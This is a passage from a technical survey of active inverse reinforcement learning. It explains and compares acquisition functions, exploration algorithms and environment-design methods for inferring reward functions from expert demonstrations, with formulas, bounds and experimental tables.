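Asking for single actions is awkward in tasks such as driving, where a person can drive for a minute more easily than label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed an acquisition function for whole trajectories in 2023. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner averages the expert's action probabilities over the posterior to get a predicted policy, and then scores each starting state by

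action entropy(s₀) = average over predicted trajectories from s₀ of Σ H(next action in sₜ)

where the sum runs over the states sₜ on the trajectory. The learner thus looks for trajectories on which it cannot predict the expert's actions.

But an action can be unpredictable even if the learner knows the reward function exactly. Bajgar and colleagues built a 6-by-6 grid in which one corner is a "jail" that nobody can leave. All five actions there have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks each with a probability of 20%. The entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits per step, which is the maximum for five actions, so no other starting state can have a higher score over the same number of steps. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration from the jail. It learns nothing from the demonstration, so the scores stay the same and it asks for another one from there.

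This is the mistake of choosing by H(Y) alone, as in the earlier temperature sensor example. In the jail, knowing the reward would not make the expert more predictable, so the expected information gain is zero. The same thing happens in any environment with terminal states, where actions have no effect, if the learner asks for single actions and may choose those states.

Policy entropy is safe from the jail. Every sampled reward function gives each action a probability of 20% there, so all the samples fall into the same bin and the score is zero. Its weakness is that it responds to any disagreement about probabilities, even if all the samples agree on which action is best. Bajgar and colleagues compare two states, with β = 2:

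| | Worth of the first action | Worth of the second action | Policy entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action known | 5 or 7, equally likely | 1 | 1.0 | 0.00015 bits |
| Best action unknown | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) | 0.860 | 0.085 bits |

In the state where the learner knows the best action, the expert's policy takes one of two forms with equal probability, so the entropy is 1. In the other state, the two actions are equally good with a probability of 82%, and each is the better one with a probability of 9%, so the entropy is 0.860. A learner that asks about the state with the higher entropy therefore chooses the first, although it already knows the best action there.

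The scores in this example count every distinct probability as a separate value. The example fails with the bins that Lopes and colleagues use. The expert takes the better action with a probability of either 99.97% or 99.9994%, and both fall into the top bin, so the state scores zero. The problem remains when the differences in value are smaller. If the first action is better by either 0.25 or 1, the expert takes it 62% or 88% of the time. With ten bins, these figures fall into different bins, so the state scores 1.0 even though it is certain which action is best.

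### Asking for information about the reward

Bajgar and colleagues propose two acquisition functions based on expected information gain. Reward-EIG is the information that a trajectory τ from starting state s₀ would give about the reward function:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = average of log p(τ | s₀, R) − log p(τ | s₀)

The average runs over reward functions R from the posterior and over trajectories that an expert with reward R would produce. To estimate it, the learner

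1. samples N reward functions from the posterior,
2. simulates the expert from s₀ under each of them,
3. computes the probability of every simulated trajectory under the reward function that produced it, and its average probability under all N, and
4. averages the difference between the logarithms.

A trajectory scores highly if it is much more likely under its own reward function than under the others. In the jail, each trajectory is equally likely under every reward function, so the difference is zero.

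The estimate cannot exceed log N, because the average in the third step always includes the trajectory's own reward function with weight 1/N. With the 20 samples that Bajgar and colleagues used in their 2024 workshop paper, the limit is 4.3 bits, so the estimator cannot rank starting states that would each reveal more information than that.

The workshop paper also reduces the number of simulations. The learner first simulates a few trajectories from every state. It then adds simulations wherever the estimate plus three times its uncertainty is highest, so it runs few from states that are clearly uninformative. The plain method needed about twice as many simulated trajectories to do equally well.

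Whether to ask for trajectories or single actions depends on how much effort each takes the expert. In the workshop experiments, a whole trajectory was more useful than a single action. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of single actions was more useful than one trajectory, because the learner could choose every state instead of only the first. The advantage of whole trajectories mostly disappeared on the grid with the jail, where nearly all the information came from the expert's first action in a few places.

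### Asking for information about the learner's mistakes

A learner that only needs a good policy can ignore much of the reward function. For example, once it knows that lava is worse than any detour, it does not need to know how much worse. Bajgar and colleagues' other acquisition function, PAC-EIG, is designed to find a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, meaning one whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

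Choosing demonstrations by how much they reveal about the total regret would not work. Suppose the learner can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky actions, one worth 50 and the other −100. It does not know which risky action is which, so it takes the safe action, and its regret is certain to be 50. The expert's choice would show the learner how to avoid this regret but would give no information about its size.

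PAC-EIG instead tracks how the learner's action in each state compares with every alternative. With π as the learner's policy, the immediate regret relative to action a is

max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s)))

where the Q-values assume optimal behaviour afterwards. A mistake therefore counts only in the state where the learner makes it, which also avoids the problem with value at risk. Each comparison gets one of three labels: correct if the immediate regret is zero, approximately correct if it is below (1 − γ)ε, and incorrect otherwise. PAC-EIG is the expected information that the expert's trajectory gives about the whole set of labels.

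The learner again works from posterior samples. It labels every comparison under each sampled reward function and pools the samples whose labels all match. Within each pool, it averages the expert's action probabilities. The score is the average logarithm of the ratio between a simulated trajectory's probability under its own pool and its probability under all the samples together. The method approximates these trajectory probabilities by multiplying the averaged probabilities of the individual actions, which ignores the information that earlier actions carry about later ones within a pool.

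All the labels are certain in the state where the best action is known to be the one worth 5 or 7, so PAC-EIG is zero there and the learner asks about the other state.

A variant multiplies each immediate regret by the discounted number of visits the learner's policy is expected to make to that state. The policy regret is the sum of these products over all states, so the variant concentrates on mistakes that would lower the policy's return. The weighting may also matter on a large grid. With 100 states and five actions there are 400 labels, and a few hundred samples will rarely agree on all of them. If every sample ends up in its own pool, PAC-EIG measures nearly the same thing as Reward-EIG. Weighting counts all comparisons in unvisited states as correct, so more samples can match.

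### How strong the guarantee is

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches its target after a limited number of questions on average. They show that until the target is met, some state must offer at least a minimum amount of information.

If a policy's immediate regret is at most Δ in every state, its total regret is at most Δ/(1 − γ). A policy with a total regret of at least ε must therefore have an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)ε in some state. If the target is unmet, the total regret is this large with a probability of at least δ, so at least one of the |S| states has an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)ε with a probability of at least δ/|S|. In that state, at least one of the |A| − 1 other actions is better than the learner's action by at least (1 − γ)ε with a probability of at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)).

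The learner's own action also has a fair chance of being the best. During learning, the policy takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, and with |A| actions this likelihood is at least 1/|A|. If the learner's action is best, the noisy expert takes it at least as often as the alternative. If the alternative is better by (1 − γ)ε, the expert takes it at least e^(β(1−γ)ε) times as often. The two possibilities thus predict different behaviour, and one expert action in this state gives at least

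δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

nats of information about the labels, where a nat is 1.44 bits. The labels for all possible policies together have an entropy of at most |S||A|(|A| − 1) ln 3 nats. Dividing this total by the minimum gain gives the limit on the expected number of questions.

For 64 states, four actions, ε = δ = 0.1, β = 2 and γ = 0.9, the minimum gain is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats and the total is 844 nats, so the limit is about 2.4 × 10¹² questions. Halving ε or doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the limit.

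This number is large partly because nearly equal actions are hard to tell apart. If two actions' values differ by (1 − γ)ε = 0.01, an expert with β = 2 takes the better one only 50.5% of the time. The learner would need about 10,000 observations to bring the standard error down to that half a percentage point. But most choices in a typical environment are not so close, and the proof assumes the worst case at all its other steps too. In an experiment with 100 states, five actions and β = 4, the limit is about 9 × 10¹², but the occupancy-weighted variant reached the target within 50 questions. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, but it does establish that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck in a jail while the policy is still unreliable.

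They describe it as the first such guarantee for active IRL with a noisy expert. However, Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proved a bound for noisy experts when the learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions. They extend Nowak's generalised binary search to more than two actions. The learner asks about the state where the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, are most divided over the best action. It finds the right candidate with a probability of at least 1 − δ after

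(1/λ) × ln(N/δ)

questions, where N is the number of candidates and λ depends on the noise and on how well the states can divide the candidates. Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 10% of the time and the learner allows for 20%. If the states divide the candidates well, λ is 0.094, and 1,000 candidates with δ = 0.1 take about 98 questions.

This much smaller number requires strong assumptions. Each candidate must have a single best action in every state. Any two states must also be connected by a chain of states in which at most one candidate's best action changes from one state to the next. The corridor meets this condition, since moving the start by one step changes the best direction for at most one value of y. A grid where every square has an independent reward fails it, and Melo and Lopes point out that the candidates then include every possible policy and active learning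 can bring only a negligible improvement.

### Results on grids

Bajgar and colleagues tested the acquisition functions on three kinds of grid, each with 16 random seeds. The simulated expert was Boltzmann-rational, and the learner was given β.

The first was the 6-by-6 grid with the jail. It had a goal worth 100 and three types of obstacle whose penalties the learner had to learn. With both Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. With action entropy, it asked only about the jail.

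The second was a 10-by-10 grid with an independent random reward in every square, and the finished policy would start from only two of the squares. The learner asked for single actions. Occupancy-weighted PAC-EIG did much better than the other methods and reduced the true regret to zero by the 50th question. Value at risk was competitive with Reward-EIG in reducing uncertainty about the reward, but both had higher regret. The weighting seems to explain the advantage, since plain PAC-EIG performed about as well as Reward-EIG and value at risk.

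The third was an 8-by-8 grid where the policy could start anywhere and the expert was noisier. Here value at risk roughly matched the two information-based methods in both regret and uncertainty about the reward. Policy entropy and action entropy did worse. Action entropy made little progress after about 50 questions because the learner kept returning to squares where several actions were about equally good. If the policy may start in any square, errors matter everywhere, and learning the reward is nearly the same as learning to act.

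These results seem to conflict with Lopes and colleagues' finding that active learning does not help when rewards are independent. One possible reason is that a learner has to ask a noisy expert more than once in many squares, so it can save questions by skipping squares where it already knows enough. On the 10-by-10 grid, it could also skip squares its policy would not visit. Both savings are possible even when an answer in one square does not reveal the best action in another.

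The choice of acquisition function also has little effect on computing time, because computing the scores took negligible time compared with sampling from the posterior, which took between five seconds and five minutes per question. The experiments do not show how well the methods work with real people, whose mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann formula.

### When the learner does not know the dynamics

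All these methods assume that the learner knows where every action leads and can place the expert in any state. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop both assumptions. Their learner starts each episode in the same state and has to reach other states by acting. In each state it reaches, it observes which action the expert recommends and where its own action leads. In their illustration, four paths lead to different objects, and the expert recommends a path to a carrot. The expert might prefer the treasure at the end of another path but consider it too hard to reach, so the recommendation is ambiguous until the learner finds out how difficult the paths are.

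Lindner and colleagues build on a 2021 analysis by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, which splits the error in the inferred reward into a part from misjudging the dynamics and a part from misjudging the expert's policy. That analysis assumes the learner can query a simulator for any state and action, without having to travel there. Lindner and colleagues adapt the analysis to undiscounted episodes of H steps, in which the reward may depend on the step and is at most R_max.

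They do not settle on one reward function but estimate the whole consistent set. For every reward function in the true set there is one in the estimated set that differs from it, at step h, by at most

A(s, a) × |error in the expert's probability of a| + Σ V(s′) × |error in the probability of s′|

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and A(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the expert's choice. Neither can exceed (H − h)R_max. Standard confidence intervals for the two errors then give a bound that depends only on n, the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state at that step:

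C(s, a) = (H − h)R_max × min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n))

The factor ℓ grows with the logarithm of n and of the size of the problem. These intervals are so cautious that, with ten states, four actions, ten steps and 90% confidence, C stays at its maximum until the learner has tried an action about 175 times.

Their algorithm, AceIRL, sends the learner towards states where C is large. An uncertain state matters only if a policy can reach it, so the algorithm adds up the uncertainty along the way:

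E_h(s, a) = min((H − h)R_max, C(s, a) + average of the largest E_{h+1}(s′, a′) over the next state s′)

Apart from the cap, this is the Bellman equation with uncertainty in place of reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore find a policy that collects as much uncertainty as possible. The learner explores with that policy and stops when four times the largest E in the starting state is at most ε.

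This greedy version has two weaknesses. It explores for a batch of episodes before updating, without accounting for the uncertainty its first visits will remove, and it explores routes that no sensible policy would take. The full version predicts how each exploration policy would shrink the intervals, and counts only the uncertainty about policies that could still be close to optimal. It then finds the exploration policy by solving a convex optimisation problem.

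With a simulator, spreading the queries evenly over all states, actions and steps needs on the order of

H⁵ R_max² |S||A| / ε²

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Lindner and colleagues prove the same order for AceIRL without a simulator. Ten states, four actions and ten steps with rewards of up to 1 give four million samples for ε = 1, before constants and logarithms. The full version has a second bound, which can be much smaller if the best action in each state is clearly better than the rest and the learner updates its exploration policy often.

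These are upper limits, so a simulator could still help even though they are equal. In the experiments, the learner had to find a policy whose regret was below 40% of the difference between the best and the worst policy. The table gives the average number of samples over 50 seeds. The exploring learners updated their policy every 50 episodes in the first two environments and after every episode in the others.

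| Environment | Simulator, even sampling | Simulator, method of Metelli and colleagues | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Grid | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random dynamics | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

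In the four paths and double chain environments, where the learner has to travel far to learn anything, full AceIRL needed 40% to 51% fewer samples than random exploration. The better simulator method needed only a seventh to a tenth as many samples as AceIRL. In the grid and the random environments, where the learner quickly reaches everything, the choice of exploration method hardly mattered.

Greedy exploration did worse than random exploration on the four paths, and larger batches made it worse still. With 200 episodes between updates, it needed 52,000 samples, while the full version needed 16,160. Relying on outdated estimates of its own uncertainty can therefore make a learner do worse than exploring at random.

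Exploration removes only the errors that come from limited data. With enough samples, the estimated set approaches the true set of reward functions consistent with the expert's choices in this environment, which still includes the all-zero reward. AceIRL leaves the choice among these functions to a separate IRL algorithm, and exploring the same environment further cannot improve that choice.

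## Choosing environments in which the current estimate would do worst

A demonstration in a new environment may settle questions about the expert's reward that further exploration of the old one cannot. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (draft 2022, full paper 2024), Thomas Kleine Büning, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis propose a rule for choosing that environment. The learner looks for the one where acting on its current estimate of the reward would lose the most, and asks the expert to act there.

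### Bayesian regret and the maximin environment

The rule is based on the expected policy regret from earlier sections, under the name of Bayesian regret. For a machine that follows policy π in an environment with dynamics T, it is

BR(T, π) = average over R of [V*(R, T) − V(R, T, π)]

where V* is the value of the best policy and the average is weighted by the learner's beliefs. A sensible machine would use the policy with the smallest Bayesian regret. The learner therefore scores each environment by the regret of that policy and picks the environment with the highest score:

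maximum over T of the minimum over π of BR(T, π)

The minimum is easy to find, because the best policy under uncertainty is, as before, the one that is optimal for the average reward function R̄. The 2022 version uses this, and the fact that values are linear in the reward, to rewrite the score of an environment as

average over R of V*(R, T) − V*(R̄, T)

The first term is the average reward a machine would get if it learned the reward function before acting, and the second is the reward it expects to get now. The score is therefore the most that information about the reward function could increase the machine's expected reward in that environment.

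Suppose that at the earlier fork, where y is worth 4 on average, y is one step away and the expert is perfect. The scores are then as follows.

| Extra steps to x | Machine goes to | Expected information gain | Regret score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 bits | 0 |
| 5 | x | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |
| 7 | x | 1 bit | 0.55 |
| 9 | y | 1 bit | 0.84 |
| 11 | y | 1 bit | 0.51 |
| 16 | y | 0.81 bits | 0.19 |
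| 22 | y | 0 bits | 0 |

Both criteria favour the fork with nine extra steps, but only the regret score ranks it above the forks with seven and eleven. Moving both objects ten steps farther away lowers the best regret score from 0.84 to 0.29, because discounting shrinks the loss from a mistake, but a perfect expert's choice there remains exactly as informative.

In any environment where one policy is best under every candidate reward function, as at the fork with equal distances, the score is zero no matter how uncertain the learner is about the rewards. The learner therefore uses no demonstrations to learn about rewards that could never change what the machine should do in any available environment. This answers the earlier objection to uncertainty-based criteria.

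If the score is positive, a perfect expert's behaviour can reveal something about which candidate is correct. If the expert behaved identically under all the candidates, that behaviour would be optimal for all of them and the score would be zero. But the behaviour may reveal little even when the score is high. Suppose the machine has a 1% chance of losing 100 in one maze and a 50% chance of losing 1 in another. The scores are 1 and 0.5, so the learner picks the first maze, even though finding out whether the machine is wrong there yields only 0.08 bits, compared with one bit in the second. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to avoid large losses, but it can be a slow way to learn the whole reward function.

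### When the regret reaches zero

Kleine Büning, Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a lemma about when the learner can stop. If the highest score among the environments in the collection is zero, the average reward function R̄ gives an optimal policy in all of them.

Bayesian regret is a weighted average of losses, none of which can be negative. If the average is zero, the loss is zero under every reward function that the learner still considers possible. The policy that is optimal for R̄ is therefore also optimal for each of those reward functions, including the true one if it is among them.

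The lemma does not require the learner to have identified the reward. If the collection contained only forks with up to three extra steps to x, the lemma's condition would hold before the first demonstration. The lemma also does not cover environments outside the collection, so a machine that later met a fork with nine extra steps could still choose wrongly.

With a noisy expert, no candidate's probability reaches zero, so the regret usually shrinks without vanishing. But if the highest score is ε and the learner assigns probability p to the true reward function, the machine loses at most ε/p in any environment of the collection, because that loss alone contributes p times its size to the average. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.2, the loss is at most 0.05.

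### ED-BIRL

Environment design for Bayesian IRL (ED-BIRL) combines the maximin rule with the Bayesian method from the first section. In each round, the learner

1. samples reward functions from its beliefs, given all the demonstrations so far,
2. averages the samples to get R̄,
3. finds the environment with the highest regret score under these samples, and
4. observes the expert in that environment.

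After the last round, the learner computes its beliefs from all the demonstrations together. It can multiply their probabilities as before, even though they come from several environments, as long as it computes the Q-values for each demonstration with the dynamics under which the expert acted.

In a conference talk on the method, the researchers gave an example with two candidate reward functions, with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In one maze, the machine's route reaches a goal in six steps under either candidate, so the score is zero. In the other, the goal is six steps away under the likelier candidate and twelve steps away under the other. The machine goes to the nearer location and gets no reward if the goal is not there. The score is 0.3 × 0.9¹², or 0.085, so the method selects the second maze for a demonstration.

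The third step is the hard one when there are many environments. In one experiment, the learner could choose among 15 sets of transition probabilities in each of 50 states, which makes about 6 × 10⁵⁸ environments. When the choices in different states are independent like this, the learner can build a good environment state by state. It starts from rough values for every sampled reward function and for R̄. In each state, it selects the transitions that maximise

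average over R of (best expected next value under R) − (best expected next value under R̄)

It then updates all the values with the Bellman equation and repeats until they settle. This procedure, called extended value iteration, approximates the maximin environment without listing the alternatives.

In that experiment, the learner saw one trajectory per round for ten rounds. The available environments differed from a base environment in at most a quarter of the probability of each action's outcomes. The researchers tested the learned reward on 500 other environments and averaged the results over five random problems. ED-BIRL had a smaller loss in every round than learning in random environments or in the base environment alone. It did slightly better than learning in the base environment even when the reward was tested there.

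### Three goals and lava

The clearest example is a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert walked to the nearest goal it could reach. The learner could add, move or remove obstacles, but not move the goals or the lava. It chose three mazes and saw two trajectories in each.

In a fixed maze, the expert went to the goal in the top right corner every time, so the learner never found the other two goals. Random mazes, in which each square had an obstacle with probability 0.3, also failed to reveal all the goals. Some of these mazes left the expert's route unchanged, and others were impossible to solve. With ED-BIRL, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds. Once it knew about one goal, it blocked the way there, which forced the expert to reveal another.

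The researchers consider demonstrations in unsolvable mazes wasted. Choosing mazes by their regret score avoids this, because all policies do equally well in an unsolvable maze. Villin and colleagues later found, however, that such mazes can be informative.

On a second layout, ED-BIRL again revealed all three goals in three rounds, while the fixed and the random mazes revealed one each. Random mazes had still not revealed all three after eight rounds, even when the researchers ruled out obstacles near the start that might trap the expert. These individual examples show how the method works, but without averages over many layouts, they don't show how large its advantage typically is.

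### ED-AIRL

Sampling from the posterior is too slow for robots with continuous positions and movements. The researchers therefore developed a second version, ED-AIRL, based on the adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) of Fu and colleagues. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the expert and a discriminator to tell the two apart. The discriminator gives the probability that a step came from the expert:

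D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, s′)) / (exp(f(s, s′)) + π(a | s))

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the learned reward and the terms in h are potential shaping. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, s′) − log π(a | s), so the policy learns to act as an entropy-regularised agent with reward f. If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert, so D is one half and f equals log π(a | s).

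The formula of Cao and colleagues from the first section explains what g and h then represent. For λ = 1, deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, it gives

log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form as f, so g can match the true reward r and h can match the value function V. The reward is the same in every environment, but V changes with the dynamics. AIRL-ME, the extension to multiple environments, therefore trains one g for all environments and a separate h, policy and discriminator for each. If the environments shared a single h, g would have to account for the differences between their value functions.

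AIRL produces a single reward function rather than a posterior, so ED-AIRL needs another way to represent the learner's uncertainty. After k environments, the learner has k separate estimates R₁, …, R_k, each from the demonstrations in one environment, and treats them as equally likely. In place of R̄, it uses the AIRL-ME estimate from all the demonstrations. It then chooses the environment where the optimal policy for the AIRL-ME estimate loses the most, on average, under the separate estimates.

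This substitute is crude. In ED-BIRL, every sampled reward function has to fit all the data, so the samples become more alike as demonstrations accumulate. In ED-AIRL, R₁ keeps its full weight even if later demonstrations contradict it, so the regret need not approach zero and the lemma no longer applies. The choice of the second environment has an even weaker basis, because the best guess and R₁ are then two estimates from the same demonstrations and differ only through randomness in training.

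### Results on continuous control

The researchers tested ED-AIRL in a continuous maze, where the agent collects targets in any order, and on four simulated bodies that must move forward: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Ant. For each task, they made 20 demonstration environments and 10 separate test environments by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the body's proportions.

Every method received 50 expert trajectories. ED-AIRL and a version that chose environments at random received ten from each of five environments, or five from each of ten for the maze, starting with the base environment. Ordinary AIRL received all 50 from the base environment, as did two imitation methods that copy behaviour without estimating a reward: behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's actions, and GAIL, which uses a discriminator. A third imitation method, RIME, learned one robust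 policy from several randomly chosen environments.

The table gives average scores and standard errors on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task and environments | ED-AIRL | Random choice | AIRL | RIME | GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, demonstration | 68 ± 4 | 52 ± 7 | 33 ± 9 | −105 ± 12 | 20 ± 5 | 11 ± 0 |
| Maze, test | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | −52 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 22 ± 0 |
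| Hopper, demonstration | 63 ± 7 | 59 ± 6 | 38 ± 3 | 61 ± 1 | 40 ± 2 | 32 ± 1 |
| Hopper, test | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 53 ± 2 | 34 ± 1 | 27 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah, demonstration | 40 ± 11 | 40 ± 13 | 29 ± 9 | −21 ± 8 | −12 ± 2 | −23 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah, test | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −11 ± 9 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer, demonstration | 80 ± 19 | 45 ± 4 | 40 ± 9 | −5 ± 1 | 111 ± 0 | 124 ± 1 |
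| Swimmer, test | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | −4 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |
| Ant, demonstration | −71 ± 3 | −73 ± 3 | −73 ± 3 | −43 ± 9 | 69 ± 3 | 62 ± 1 |
| Ant, test | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | −45 ± 8 | 75 ± 4 | 69 ± 1 |

The paper's main table leaves out Ant and gives cloning scores of −12 and −6 on Hopper. Both scores match GAIL's on HalfCheetah and are probably a copying error, so the table above uses the appendix figures.

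On Swimmer, GAIL and cloning did better than every method that learned a reward. Cloning scored 130 in the test environments, so the "experts" trained there were far from optimal. Evidently, a swimming style learned in the base environment works well under other gravities and body shapes, so inferring a reward and training a new policy only adds opportunities for error. On Ant, GAIL and cloning worked, while RIME and all the reward learners did worse than a random policy. AIRL had failed on this task before, and more environments did not help.

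The reward function that AIRL learned from the base maze transferred poorly because it favoured collecting the targets in the expert's order, from right to left. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, the agent lost reward for collecting the others. The reward function that ED-AIRL learned did not depend on the order.

### Several environments or well-chosen ones

Unlike AIRL, ED-AIRL uses several environments and chooses which ones. The version that chooses environments at random makes it possible to separate the effects of these two changes. These are the gains in the test environments, excluding Ant.

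| Task | Gain from using several random environments | Further gain from choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 18 |
| Hopper | 22 | −4 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | −5 |
| Swimmer | 9 | 16 |
| Average | 14 | 6 |

Choosing environments helped in the maze and on Swimmer, but not on Hopper or HalfCheetah. The evidence for using several environments is stronger than the evidence for choosing them this way. If the results are independent, the average gain is about two and a half standard errors from having several environments and about one from choosing them. In the demonstration environments, some of which the learner had already seen, each step added about 14 points.

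The experiment may understate the value of choosing environments. To save time, the learner compared only five randomly drawn candidates in each round, or ten in the maze, so it often could not pick the best of the 20. Over five runs in the maze, it consistently avoided mazes similar to the base maze and one where the agent could not move, in line with the theory. Its lower-quartile score in the test mazes was 52, compared with 30 for random choice, so it had fewer bad failures.

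More demonstrations in the same environment did not substitute for new environments. In the maze, ED-AIRL levelled off at about 65% of expert performance after 25 trajectories, while AIRL did not improve significantly with more trajectories.

### The cost of looking for the worst case

To score one candidate environment, ED-AIRL must train a policy for the best guess and another for each separate estimate. The numbers of estimates and choices both grow with the number of rounds m, so the total number of policies is proportional to m² times the number of candidates. With five rounds and five candidates per round, the learner trains 70 policies just to choose environments. With ten rounds and ten candidates per round, it trains 540.

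A five-round run took half a day to a full day on one machine, which is acceptable if an expert's time costs much more than computing. The researchers also found AIRL unstable and asked for several demonstrations per environment, partly to make its estimates more reliable.

### Maximising the entropy of behaviour

In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) instead choose environments that, according to Villin and colleagues, maximise the entropy of the expert's behaviour. Nitschke and colleagues report theoretical and experimental evidence that their algorithm finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning.

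The behaviour maps in *Discovering User Types* (2023) help to explain why entropy is a natural choice. A behaviour map divides a person's possible characteristics into regions, each of which leads to a single behaviour in a given environment. Observing the behaviour can reveal the region but not the person's position within it. A map can divide reward functions in the same way. For a perfect expert, the entropy of behaviour equals the expected information gain, as at the fork, and it is highest when there are many equally likely regions.

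If the expert is noisy, the entropy of the observed actions also includes that noise, so maximising this entropy could lead the learner to the jail from the previous section. Taking the entropy over the optimal policies of the candidate reward functions avoids this problem. Neither version measures how bad a mistake would be.

### Finding the flaws in a hand-written reward

A similar idea can help people who write reward functions themselves. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a self-driving car, then repeatedly finds traffic situations where it leads to bad driving and revises it. The paper's system proposes such situations before the car meets them on the road.

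Following *Inverse Reward Design*, they treat the engineer's reward function as a proxy, which is reliable only in the environments that the engineer had in mind. An engineer with true reward w writes the proxy w̃ with a probability proportional to

exp(β × reward under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in those environments)

The system uses Bayes' theorem to update its estimate of w after each proxy. It then proposes the environment where the engineer's next proxy should give the most information about w. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that this next proxy will be the true reward.

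The system tends to find failures even though it does not look for them directly. A new proxy is informative only where the remaining candidates lead to different behaviour, which is also where acting on the wrong one can lead to high regret. In simulations of a car merging into the left lane, He and Dragan found that the proposed environments exposed more regret than random ones or those with the most nearby obstacles. Some of the proposed environments looked easy. In one, the current reward function led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Learning from the proposed environments also reduced regret in separate test environments faster than learning from either alternative.

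They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write reward functions for the same task. When the system chose the environments, the experts' final designs led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road. The system also found subtler problems, including near misses, that a search for rule violations would have overlooked.

The system must solve a planning problem for every sampled reward function in every candidate environment, and it needs a collection of environments that covers the situations the car will meet. He and Dragan acknowledge having no formal guarantee that the system will find edge cases. Kleine Büning, Villin and Dimitrakakis also do not prove how many demonstrations their learner needs before its reward function transfers to other environments.

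## Choosing environments by information gain, with guarantees: Villin and colleagues, 2026

Villin and colleagues' learner chooses the dynamics in which the expert acts, as ED-BIRL and ED-AIRL do, but it ranks them by how much they would reveal about the reward. Villin and colleagues also prove a bound, which those two methods lack, on the number of demonstrations needed before the learned reward works well in every available environment.

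### The setting

The learner has a finite set of environments with the same states, actions and reward function but different dynamics. In each of n rounds, it picks one environment and observes m expert trajectories of H steps each. Rewards are not discounted. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), so the learner only has to find the weights θ. In the simplest case, each state-action pair has its own feature, and θ lists the rewards of all pairs.

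The expert is entropy-regularised, and the learner is given the entropy weight λ. The aim is to minimise the worst policy regret across the set of environments. Villin and colleagues count the entropy bonus as part of a policy's value, so a policy that acts exactly like the noisy expert has zero regret.

### Curvature as information

Let V_P(θ) be the value that the expert obtains under dynamics P. Its slope in θ is the average total of each feature over the expert's trajectories. Its curvature, the matrix M_P of second derivatives, therefore shows how quickly these totals change when the reward changes. If the dynamics are deterministic, the curvature in a direction v is

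vᵀM_P v = (1/λ) × variance of v · φ(τ)

where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along a trajectory τ. An environment is thus informative about a change in the reward if the expert's own trajectories differ in how much of that change they would collect. With random dynamics, the formula counts only the differences that come from the expert's choices and leaves out those due to luck.

Zero curvature means the change never affects behaviour in that environment, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal it. One such change, on the chessboard from an earlier section, adds 1 to every black square and subtracts 1 from every white one. Any change to the reward of a square the expert cannot reach also has zero curvature. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the directions of zero curvature do not depend on θ, so the learner can find them before the first demonstration by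 computing the curvature for an expert who acts at random.

The size of the curvature elsewhere does depend on θ. These are the figures for a single choice at the earlier fork, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, when only the worth of object y is unknown:

| Worth of y | Curvature, x and y both 4 steps away | Curvature, x 10 steps away and y 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.158 |
| 7 | 0.046 | 0.043 |

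If y is worth 5, the second fork is ten times as informative. If y is worth 7, the expert nearly always takes y at the second fork, so the equal-distance fork is slightly more informative. The learner therefore needs a rough idea of the reward before it can rank environments by curvature. Expected information gain avoids this problem by averaging over a prior, but it requires much more computation.

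### From curvature to regret

After each round, the learner picks the θ under which the expert's predicted feature totals best match the observed ones. It ignores mismatches in directions that an environment cannot identify, because they are pure noise. Let M be the sum of the curvature matrices of all the environments chosen so far, one for each round, and let u be the error in the estimate of θ. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, with high probability

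uᵀMu ≤ ρ²

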